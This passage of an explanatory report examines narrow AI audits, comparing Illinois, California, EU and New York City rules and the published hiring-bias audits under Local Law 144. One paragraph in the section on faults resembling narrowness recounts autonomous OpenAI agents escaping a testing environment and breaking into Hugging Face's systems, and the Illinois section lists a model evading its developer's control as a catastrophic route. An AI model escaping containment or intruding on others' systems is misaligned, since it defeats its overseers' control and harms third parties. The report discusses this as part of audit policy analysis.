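# Single-property AI audits: what happens to everything the auditor is not told to check

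## What is an audit, and what makes one narrow?

In an AI audit, someone who did not build or run an AI system examines it, or the organisation that makes or uses it, against stated criteria and writes a report on the result. Governments have begun to require such audits by law, and the law often gives the auditor only one thing to check. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits of software that employers use in hiring and promotion. Such software may also turn away good candidates or leak applicants' personal data, but an auditor told to check only for bias has no duty to look for these problems. An audit limited in this way is a single-property audit, and anything that matters about the system but falls outside the auditor's instructions is an unexamined property.

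### Terms and parties

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI and comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) describe an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far the audited organisation fulfils the audit criteria. The criteria are the requirements the auditor compares the evidence against. Somebody has to set them before the work starts, as ISO/IEC's companion vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), states explicitly. Hoyle, in *Defining audit criteria, scope, frequency and methods*, calls an examination without such criteria a survey, not an audit.

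A standard is a published document that states requirements, though laws and contracts can state them too. Certification is a third party's public statement, based on an audit or similar check, that a product or firm meets the requirements. According to ISO/IEC, such a statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. In accreditation, another body vouches for the certifier's competence and impartiality. Little of this exists for AI so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies with the most capable AI systems, lists an accreditation programme for auditors as something that still needs to be set up.

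ISO defines the scope of an audit as its extent and boundaries, meaning the places, organisational units, activities and period that the auditor covers. The properties to be examined belong to the audit criteria, which ISO treats separately. Writers on AI use "scope" more loosely to include the questions that the auditor may ask. The looser sense suits a discussion of what goes unchecked, because a property can be missed when either the criteria or the scope in ISO's sense excludes it.

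A mandated audit involves four parties. An authority, usually a legislature or regulator, requires it. The auditor carries it out. The audited firm supplies the system and the records, and often pays the fee. The fourth party is the report's readers, who may be customers, job applicants, investors or officials. Accountants consider these readers the reason for the audit. The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013) is an international standard for accountants who check things other than accounts. It defines the work by its aim of raising the confidence of "intended users" other than the party responsible for the subject matter.

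Auditors also sort audits by who performs them. In a first-party audit the firm examines itself, in a second-party audit a customer examines a supplier, and in a third-party audit the auditor is neither the firm nor its customer. ISO/IEC still count an external consultant's work as first-party if the firm controls the consultant.

### Five kinds of narrowness

An invented example shows that audits can be narrow in different ways. A retail chain with forty stores buys a hiring tool that reads applications, scores a recorded interview and sends each store manager a ranked list to hire from. In one year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool puts 200 of the men and 180 of the women on the lists.

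The audit may cover only one property, in this case whether the tool treats men and women alike. The auditor then does not check whether the people on the lists turn out to be good at the job or whether the vendor stores the interview recordings securely, and there may be nobody else who does.

The audit may also use only one metric for that property. A common one is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The women's rate is 18% and the men's is 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.90, which looks reassuring. But suppose that 250 of the men and 250 of the women would do the job well, and that the tool lists 150 of those men and only 90 of those women. A capable man has a 60% chance of reaching a manager, while a capable woman has a 36% chance. Both calculations concern bias between the sexes, but only the second suggests a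 problem.

An audit may be narrow because the auditor looks at few groups or sites. Of the 1,000 women, say 200 are over fifty, and the tool lists 8 of them. That is 4%, against 21.5% of the younger women (172 of 800), and an auditor who checks only the figure for all women will miss the difference. An auditor who has records from only three of the forty stores can miss differences between stores in the same way. Some of this is unavoidable. The previous edition of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) observed that auditors work from samples because their time and resources are limited.

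An audit can also be narrow because it covers only a single moment. If the auditor tests the tool in January and the vendor retrains it in March, the findings may no longer hold. This limit is more serious for AI than for, say, a bridge. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They point out that even an unchanged model can behave differently once the company alters the filters, instructions or connected software around it.

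Finally, the auditor may examine one component of a larger system. In the retail chain, this could be the software that reads applications, without the interview scoring or the manager's choice. If managers hire only from the top five names and those are nearly always men, the number of women further down the list matters little. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 publications on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. They cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57% of the measures proposed for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. The count covers measures in the literature, so it does not establish what auditors do in practice, but it suggests that most ready-made tools are for assessing models.

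These limits are independent of one another. An auditor could check ten properties of the hiring tool in one store on one afternoon, or follow the impact ratio alone across all forty stores for years. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), following the researcher Jakob Mökander, uses "narrow" differently, to describe the audit's method. It calls an audit narrow when the auditor probes a system's outputs, and broad when the auditor also examines how the company governs the system's development. One advantage of a narrow audit in this sense is that an outsider can carry it out without the company's consent.

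None of the five makes the auditor's finding false. The impact ratio in the example really is 0.90. But a reader may then make what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", treating a partial examination as enough to judge the whole system or company. A careful reader can avoid this, at least when the report states its scope plainly, but whether actual readers do is an empirical question.

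### Why lawmakers choose narrow criteria

Narrow criteria have real advantages, which auditors and researchers have explained most clearly. Legislators may have had other motives.

Cost is the most obvious reason to keep an audit narrow. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups. They then trained a second program to estimate that gap, varying its size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the classifier's inner workings it could see. The program's size and the number of queries mattered more than access to the inner workings. An auditor may therefore be able to produce a decent fairness estimate without asking a company to open up its model, which is the request companies resist most. The classifiers were tiny and the data artificial,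 so the result may not carry over fully to commercial products. Access to the model's internals was decisive, however, in detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input, so an audit without that access is poorly equipped to notice such cheating. Broader audits also take much longer. Brundage and colleagues expect the lightest of their four levels of company audit to take weeks or a few months, and the third level to take years.

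Narrow criteria also make audits easier to compare and harder to dispute. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who have performed audits under the New York law, want criteria that let an auditor form an "unambiguous opinion" from the available evidence. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), they favour a precise and narrow scope partly because it makes audits comparable. They add that auditors without standard practices may face liability for false assurance. A company would have little basis for disputing an impact ratio in court, because two auditors with the same hiring records should arrive at the same figure. A judgement that a tool is "responsible" would be much easier to attack.

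Forensic science shows what can happen when criteria are looser. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied ASB 018, a standard for how American crime laboratories test software that interprets DNA samples. Its drafters had broad aims, including that laboratories restrict their use of the software where testing had shown it to fail. Jin and colleagues read five audit reports and found that all five could count as compliant, yet none of the laboratories had set such limits based on the failures. The standard's wording allowed this, since verbs such as "address" and "consider" can permit compliance with minimal testing or none.

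This is a good argument for precise criteria, but not for having only a few, since a law could list twenty exact tests. Cost and the limited competence of the people available to do the work are more likely reasons that lawmakers settle on one or two. Anyone with basic statistics can divide one selection rate by another, but testing a tool's security, its accuracy and its effect on managers takes several kinds of specialist. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single auditing organisation may have to bring in others to test everything.

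An accounting principle helps to show when narrow criteria are enough. According to ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, criteria are complete when they omit no relevant factor that could affect the conclusion. Completeness therefore depends on the conclusion. The impact ratio may be complete for the claim that the tool lists men and women at similar rates, but it is badly incomplete for the claim that the tool is fair. ICAEW also cautions that criteria a regulator requires may not suit a wider group of users.

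### Three faults that resemble narrowness

Critics tend to blame an audit's scope for problems that have other causes. One recent case involved several problems at once. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only external investigation. As Goyal and colleagues recount, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The seven questions limited the investigation's scope, but the power to redact concerns who controls the auditor. Adding more questions would not have changed that power.

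The first fault to distinguish from narrowness is dependence. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority. An auditor who needs the client's next contract may distort the findings, whether the audit covers one property or fifty. Lam and colleagues accept payment by the audited firm if it comes with strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for audits of AI agents, ranks auditors on a scale of independence. Self-review is at the bottom, followed by a second team in the same organisation, then a separate organisation that the audited firm engages and pays, and finally outside parties such as regulators. The protocol rightly has auditors report coverage separately from this scale.

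Weak enforcement means little happens to a firm that skips or fails the audit. If nobody fines the retail chain for not publishing a report, broadening the law's criteria would not make the chain publish one.

The remaining fault is to measure the right property badly. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), on the choice of metrics in AI impact assessments, questions whether the usual statistics are enough to capture a system's effects on fairness. Suppose that, in the retail chain example, the law counted an applicant as "selected" once the tool had opened the application. The ratio would be close to 1 whatever happened afterwards. The line between this fault and reliance on one metric is blurred, but a rough test is whether the metric needs replacing or is sound and only needs others alongside it.

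### What the evidence has to show

Whether narrow scope does harm depends on the answers to four questions. The ideal comparison for each varies the scope while holding the auditor's pay and the penalties constant, because otherwise the auditor's financial dependence or weak enforcement could also explain the result.

Displacement occurs when an unexamined property gets worse because effort shifts from it to the examined property, or because harm shifts the other way. For example, the vendor's engineers might spend the year on the impact ratio and neglect the security of the recordings. Showing displacement would require measurements from before and after the mandate, at firms subject to it and at similar firms that are not. Finding poor security after the audit would not be enough, since it may have been poor all along. The measurements are hard to obtain because the law did not require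 anyone to make them.

Crowding out happens when buyers, regulators, legislators or the public scrutinise a firm less because an audit exists. A researcher could detect it by comparing how many questions buyers ask, or how often inspectors visit, with and without an audit of the same kind of system. Reliance on an audit is weaker evidence. Jin and colleagues describe an American court that counted compliance with ASB 018 in favour of admitting DNA software's results at trial, but this does not show that the judge would have looked harder without the standard.

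Gaming means improving the reported measure without improving the property it stands for. The vendor could add women to the bottom of lists that managers never read to the end, and the impact ratio would rise while the hires stayed the same. Distinguishing gaming from false reporting takes two comparisons. The first is a backcheck, in which an independent party repeats the measurement to test whether the auditor reported truthfully. If the backcheck contradicts the report, the problem is more likely to be the auditor than the audit's scope. The second comparison is with another measure of the same property, such as the number of women hired. If the backcheck confirms the report but this other measure has not changed, the firm has probably gamed the metric.

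How useful a narrow audit is for exposing real faults depends on the alternative. A single ratio will nearly always look poor next to a thorough examination, but the realistic alternative is often no audit at all, and compared with that it may look rather good. The ratio may even work as a proxy, meaning a measured property that is a sign of others. To test this, one could thoroughly examine tools that scored well and tools that scored badly, and see whether the bad scorers had more of the other faults as well.

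## What do current AI audit rules tell the auditor to check?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a single-property audit, in which the auditor calculates impact ratios and has to do little else. The rules in Illinois, California and the European Union don't fix a single metric, and the European ones cover long lists of duties. Where these rules are narrow, it is usually because of what the auditor compares the company against.

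### Illinois: an audit of one section

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third-party auditor every year. A company qualifies if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies if that is later. A client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, describes the Act as the first law in the United States to require annual third-party audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

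Lawyers disagree about what the auditor must examine under Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the audit covers only the section on frontier AI frameworks, the published plans in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) say it covers all of the Act's obligations. The narrower reading would leave out the Act's deadlines for reporting safety incidents, its requirement that developers register with the state, and its protections for whistleblowers.

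The statute's wording supports DLA Piper. Section 10(d) requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", and the same phrase appears in the list of what the report must contain. The drafters wrote "this Act" when they meant the whole law, including in subsection (d) itself, which gives the auditor the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes "pursuant to this Act".

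The wording of Section 10 is plain, and Section 17 gives the Illinois auditor no additional duties. But Section 17 does provide one decent argument for the broad reading. It lets developers follow a federal law instead of the Illinois one if, among other conditions, the federal law requires equivalent audits. Section 17 describes these as audits of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessment and its incident reporting, so legislators may have thought their own audit covered incident reports too.

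Although Section 10 is titled "Frontier AI framework", it also requires a large developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must check compliance with all of these requirements, but need not check whether the company reported an incident within the 72 hours that Section 15 allows. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor would at least learn whether the company follows its own procedure.

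### Checking a company against its own plan

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). The company chooses the thresholds and the mitigations. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the audit "relatively modest" because the auditor verifies that a developer follows its own published framework, but doesn't evaluate what the model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate.

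A company might promise to test its models every month for their ability to help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and to withdraw any model that gives such help. If it misses a month, its auditor has a deviation to report. A rival that promises only to consider appropriate testing could run one cursory test before each release, and its auditor might find nothing wrong. The verb "consider" left the same loophole in the DNA software standard that Jin and colleagues studied. Real frameworks also contain such language. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes "we may also solicit external expert input" as a commitment that nobody can meaningfully audit.

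This gives companies a reason to promise less, particularly since a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty under the Act. A developer may also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Whether companies will respond this way is unknown, because the first audits are more than a year away.

An auditor can still examine the substance to some extent. If a company tells the public that its safeguards block help with biological weapons while its own tests show the opposite, it may have made a misleading statement, which Section 10 prohibits unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The auditor must also give a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. As DLA Piper notes, the Act does not define internal controls,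 so the scope of this assessment could depend on how demanding the auditor is. But the Act gives even a demanding auditor no benchmark for deciding that a company has set its thresholds too high.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends this limit, arguing that experts still dispute how to measure safety. Trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, called even this limited audit premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. New York had put a similar audit into its own law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, but dropped it after months of negotiation. The Center says industry heavily influenced those talks. The realistic alternative to the Illinois audit may therefore have been no audit. An outsider will now check any firm commitments a company publishes.

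### Only catastrophes count

The plan is also limited in subject. The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
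- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude most of the harm that people already complain about. A chatbot that gives wrong drug doses to 200 people in 200 separate conversations does not qualify, because there is no single incident and none of the three routes applies. The definition also excludes discrimination, leaks of personal data and defamation. It excludes harm from information that a model supplies if people can find substantially similar information from a source other than another such model. A fall in a company's share price, however large, does not count as property damage.

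The definition is defensible, because a law about rare disasters has to exclude something and other laws deal with discrimination and privacy. But a reader who sees that a developer "passed its safety audit" could easily make the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warn of.

### The Illinois report and its consequences

The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with Section 10, describe any material deviations and explain the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The company makes the redactions itself and may justify them on grounds of trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or another law. The state also receives the redacted copy. DLA Piper finds no provision that gives officials an explicit right to the full text. But the Act exempts unredacted reports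 held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

The Act does not require the company to carry out the auditor's recommendations, and a bad report brings no automatic penalty. The state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, publishes no report or skips the audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. But Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between policy and practice.

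The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. These terms and the redactions concern the auditor's independence and the public's access to the results. Critics may reasonably object to them, but they do not set the scope of the audit.

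### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

California's two laws of September 2026 do not require anyone to undergo an audit. The enacted text of the first, reproduced in CalMatters' bill database as *SB 813* (2026), says so explicitly, and a press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". SB 813 directs a state agency to decide, by 1 January 2028, how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", a designation for those with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit".

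Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs around its AI to comply with state law. In the retail chain from the previous section, such a control could be a rule that an engineer reviews the hiring tool's results every month and corrects any illegal disparity. The auditor would check that the engineer did the reviews and acted on them. The definition neither requires nor forbids the auditor to test the tool independently.

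An earlier draft of SB 813 defined the audit as an assessment of whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version in which a state commission would have written two sets of standards, a minimum set based on legal requirements and an advanced set for systems that substantially exceed them. Legislators removed both sets and replaced the assessment of the system with an assessment of the controls around it. This makes the audit easier to perform, but a company with sensible controls can still have a bad product.

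The definition lets the auditor check more than one property, since state law covers subjects as different as catastrophic risk and employment discrimination. An audit's scope depends on which laws the client hires the auditor to consider. A property that no state law regulates falls outside the definition.

AB 1405 also requires the auditor's report to state the audit's scope, results and limitations, and to suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate. The limitations include "matters within the scope of the audit that were not assessed". An auditor whose task is to examine bias controls must therefore disclose any that were not assessed, but need not mention that no one assessed security. The report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

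Neither law penalises a company for a bad report. The sanctions in AB 1405, including removal from the register, apply to auditors who break its rules. Under SB 813, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. An earlier draft would have given developers much more protection by presuming that they had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified their system.

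California could later require audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements.

### Europe's longer lists

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, is a useful test of the claim that audit mandates are narrow. The platforms it regulates use AI to recommend posts and remove illegal material, though the law is not specific to AI. Under Article 37, every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with any commitments the company has made under the EU's codes of conduct and with all the duties in the law's third chapter, including those on advertising, recommendation systems, the protection of children and complaints about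 illegal content.

Platforms must also assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights, and adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. An auditor who follows this wording has to consider whether the measures are good enough. This goes beyond the Illinois audit, which takes most of its criteria from the company's own plan.

The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor recommends measures, and the platform has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out or why it will not. The platform must publish the audit report within three months. It can redact the public version, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the complete one. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the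 law, but a negative opinion does not itself carry a penalty.

In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors recorded breaches of individual duties at several large platforms, including X. In some cases, however, they gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the public got no answer from the audit even though the law required auditors to check those duties.

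The EU's AI Act also has broad criteria, but it often doesn't require an outside auditor. Before selling a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls part of a medical device, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. This assessment checks the system against requirements that include risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, providers perform the assessment themselves, so it is at most a first-party audit. An independent body must assess some biometric systems, as well as AI components of products that already need independent assessment under EU law.

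A provider cannot legally put a system on the EU market if it fails the assessment. The Act requires a declaration of conformity, and a certificate if an independent body takes part, but it does not require a public audit report like those platforms must publish. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. EU legislators have postponed the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

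### A voluntary deadline in Washington

The United States has no federal audit mandate for AI developers. But on 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments, so a company that misses the deadline will break a promise to the president but will not violate a statute.

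Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors, so it is too early to call these audits narrow or broad. A binding rule may follow. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress have released a draft bill that would require large developers to hire federally licensed verification organisations.

### Which rules are narrow?

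| Rule | Who undergoes it | Criteria | Report | After a bad result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Section 10, chiefly the company's own catastrophic-risk plan | Compliance, deviations and internal controls; public with redactions | No duty to follow recommendations; the attorney general may sue over breaches | Adequacy of the plan, smaller harms, incident deadlines, whistleblowing |
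| California SB 813 and AB 1405, register from 2029 | Nobody has to | Controls needed to comply with state law | Scope, results, remedies and limitations; goes to the company | No penalty for the company under these laws | Direct tests of the system; matters that state law does not cover |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines in the EU | All duties in the third chapter and code commitments | Opinion and recommendations; public with redactions | Written response within a month; the Commission may fine breaches | Matters unrelated to those duties |
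| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems, often by self-assessment | Several technical and organisational requirements | Declaration, and a certificate if an outside body takes part | No access to the EU market | Uses that the Act does not class as high-risk |
| White House accord, auditors by 31 December 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Not yet clear; control standards due in January 2027 | No legal requirement | No legal penalty | Not yet clear |

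Illinois has the clearest case of an audit limited to one property. The auditor reviews many documents and procedures, but nearly all of them concern whether the developer keeps its commitments on catastrophic risk. The Digital Services Act and the AI Act are not this narrow, and California's definition can be narrow or broad, depending on the law in question.

Only the New York City law relies on a single metric, which is what critics of audits often have in mind. The Illinois law does not prescribe a number for the auditor to calculate. This removes one obvious target for gaming but also makes two auditors less likely to reach the same conclusion.

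None of the rules limits the auditor to particular groups of people or sites. The revenue and user thresholds determine which companies undergo an audit but don't affect how much the auditor examines.

Illinois and the Digital Services Act both require annual audits, but products can change within weeks. The AI Act requires a new assessment when a system changes substantially, which suits software better if companies are honest about which changes are substantial. Cooley describes a similar rule in Vietnam, where high-risk systems must undergo audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes.

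California's definition is narrow mainly because it directs the auditor to the company's controls and puts less emphasis on the AI system's behaviour. Illinois partly shares this limit, because its auditor examines the developer and nobody has to audit the businesses that build products on the developer's model. The Digital Services Act covers the platform's whole service, and the AI Act's requirements apply to the complete high-risk system.

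## What did New York's hiring-audit law reveal, and what did it miss?

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since it took effect in 2023, researchers have collected the published audits, searched employers' websites for missing ones and interviewed the auditors. More than half of the audits they found showed at least one large gap between groups, and employers had no duty to publish such gaps before the law. But few employers published an audit, and many of the published figures are based on incomplete or even invented data. The law's narrow test explains only some of these failures.

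### How the audit works

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Before using such a tool for a job in the city, an employer must make sure an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and a violation can cost an employer $500 to $1,500 a day. The vendor that built the tool has no duties under the law, though it may arrange an audit for its customers.

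*The Rules of the City of New York* require mostly arithmetic from the auditor. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

Some tools score each applicant and leave the employer to decide who advances. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants, and then calculates impact ratios in the same way. The auditor must do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. With the categories in the city's worked examples, a full audit has 23 ratios: 2 for sex, 7 for race and ethnicity, and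 14 for the combinations.

Under the "four-fifths rule", part of federal guidelines from 1978, US agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning harm to a group that can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8, which would have been 0.78 if the tool had advanced one woman fewer. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio below 0.8 may be able to justify its method, and an employer above 0.8 can still lose a discrimination case.

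Local Law 144 makes auditors calculate the impact ratio but sets no pass mark. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. An employer that published this figure could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but DCWP refers discrimination complaints to another city agency.

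The law relies on publicity. As *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes the theory, job seekers would read the audits and make better choices, and employers and vendors would adopt fairer tools to protect their reputations.

### What the ratio leaves out

The required figures cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability, pregnancy or religion. The omission of age is striking because the first algorithmic hiring bias case that the EEOC settled, in 2023, concerned a system at the tutoring company iTutorGroup that automatically rejected older applicants. The figures New York requires could not have revealed this.

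Nor does the auditor have to ask whether a tool's scores predict how well people will do the job. Suppose a vendor sold a tool that gave every applicant a random score. About half of each group would score above the median, so in a large pool of applicants every impact ratio would be close to 1. The tool would be useless to the employer and unfair to good candidates, but its audit would look excellent. (In small groups, luck matters more. If each of 12 people has an even chance of scoring above the median, there is about a 7% chance that three or fewer will do so, which was the result for the Asian women in the city's example.)

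In discrimination law, the impact ratio is usually only the start of an inquiry. If a method has an adverse impact, the next question is whether the employer can justify it. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes state rules under which the user of an AI tool with a discriminatory impact has to show that the tool is related to the job and that no less discriminatory practice would serve. Local Law 144 requires the impact ratio to be calculated but does not require employers to justify an adverse impact.

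The audit of a scoring tool can also miss bias at the employer's own cut-off. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply and that 50 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. The employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, who are 16 men and 4 women. At that cut-off, the women's impact ratio is 4% / 16% = 0.25. An auditor may report this figure, but the rules require only the one at the median.

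The employer's cut-off may not be visible in the data, because the city allows auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool, including employers hiring for different jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some of its own records or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website. They found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted what seemed to be the same results for tools made by the vendor HireVue.

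### What the published audits contained

The city keeps no public collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them. They found 44 reports from between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, counting the results for each tool and type of job as one audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. When the results for sex, for race and for the two combined are counted as separate sets, 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios were in the figures for race or for race and sex combined, so a law that required audits to compare only men with women would have uncovered none of them. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The other sets with a low ratio showed no clear pattern.

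An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), examined 13 reports from 2023 and reported that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. (It also counted nine low ratios out of 386, which would make the share nearer 98%.) This share of ratios is not comparable with the 53%, which is a share of audits, because a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. In the city's worked example of a résumé-screening tool, 22 of the 23 ratios, or 96%, are above 0.8. The other is 0.79, for Native American women, so a count of audits would include this one among those with a low ratio. The later study also used a different and much larger sample.

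A low ratio for a small group may mean very little. Only 17 Native American women applied in the city's example, and the tool selected 7 of them. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. The city lets auditors omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up 0.7%. The auditor could therefore leave out the only ratio below 0.8, but would still have to report the group's selection rate and explain the omission. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. The exemption reduces false alarms, but it can leave the same groups without a ratio every year.

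Auditors applied even this simple formula in different ways. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rules require. Yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, mostly because of how one firm, DCI Consulting Group, combined its data. Auditors did not always use the same comparison group, so two of them could get different figures from the same records.

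### Invented scores and missing applicants

Auditors should normally use records of real applicants, but they may use "test data" if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. DCWP lets auditors decide when that is the case, and requires only that the summary explain where the test data came from. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated fake scores with a random number function in Python. Such an audit will tend to produce good ratios, for the same reason as the imaginary tool with random scores, and the auditor would have no way of knowing if the real tool were badly biased. In another case, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

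Missing demographic data was a more common problem in real records. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more applicants with missing information than with complete information. The auditor must report how many applicants have missing information but leaves them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by calculating the lowest and highest selection rates that a group might really have. If *a* members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants did not give their details, the group's true selection rate lies between

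*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

Both limits assume that all the missing people belong to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit that it selected all of them.

In the example where 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women were selected, suppose that another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be between 40 / 120 = 33% and 60 / 120 = 50%, depending on how many of the 20 were selected. If the men's rate stays at 50%, as the researchers assumed for the other groups, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00, but the audit would report 0.80.

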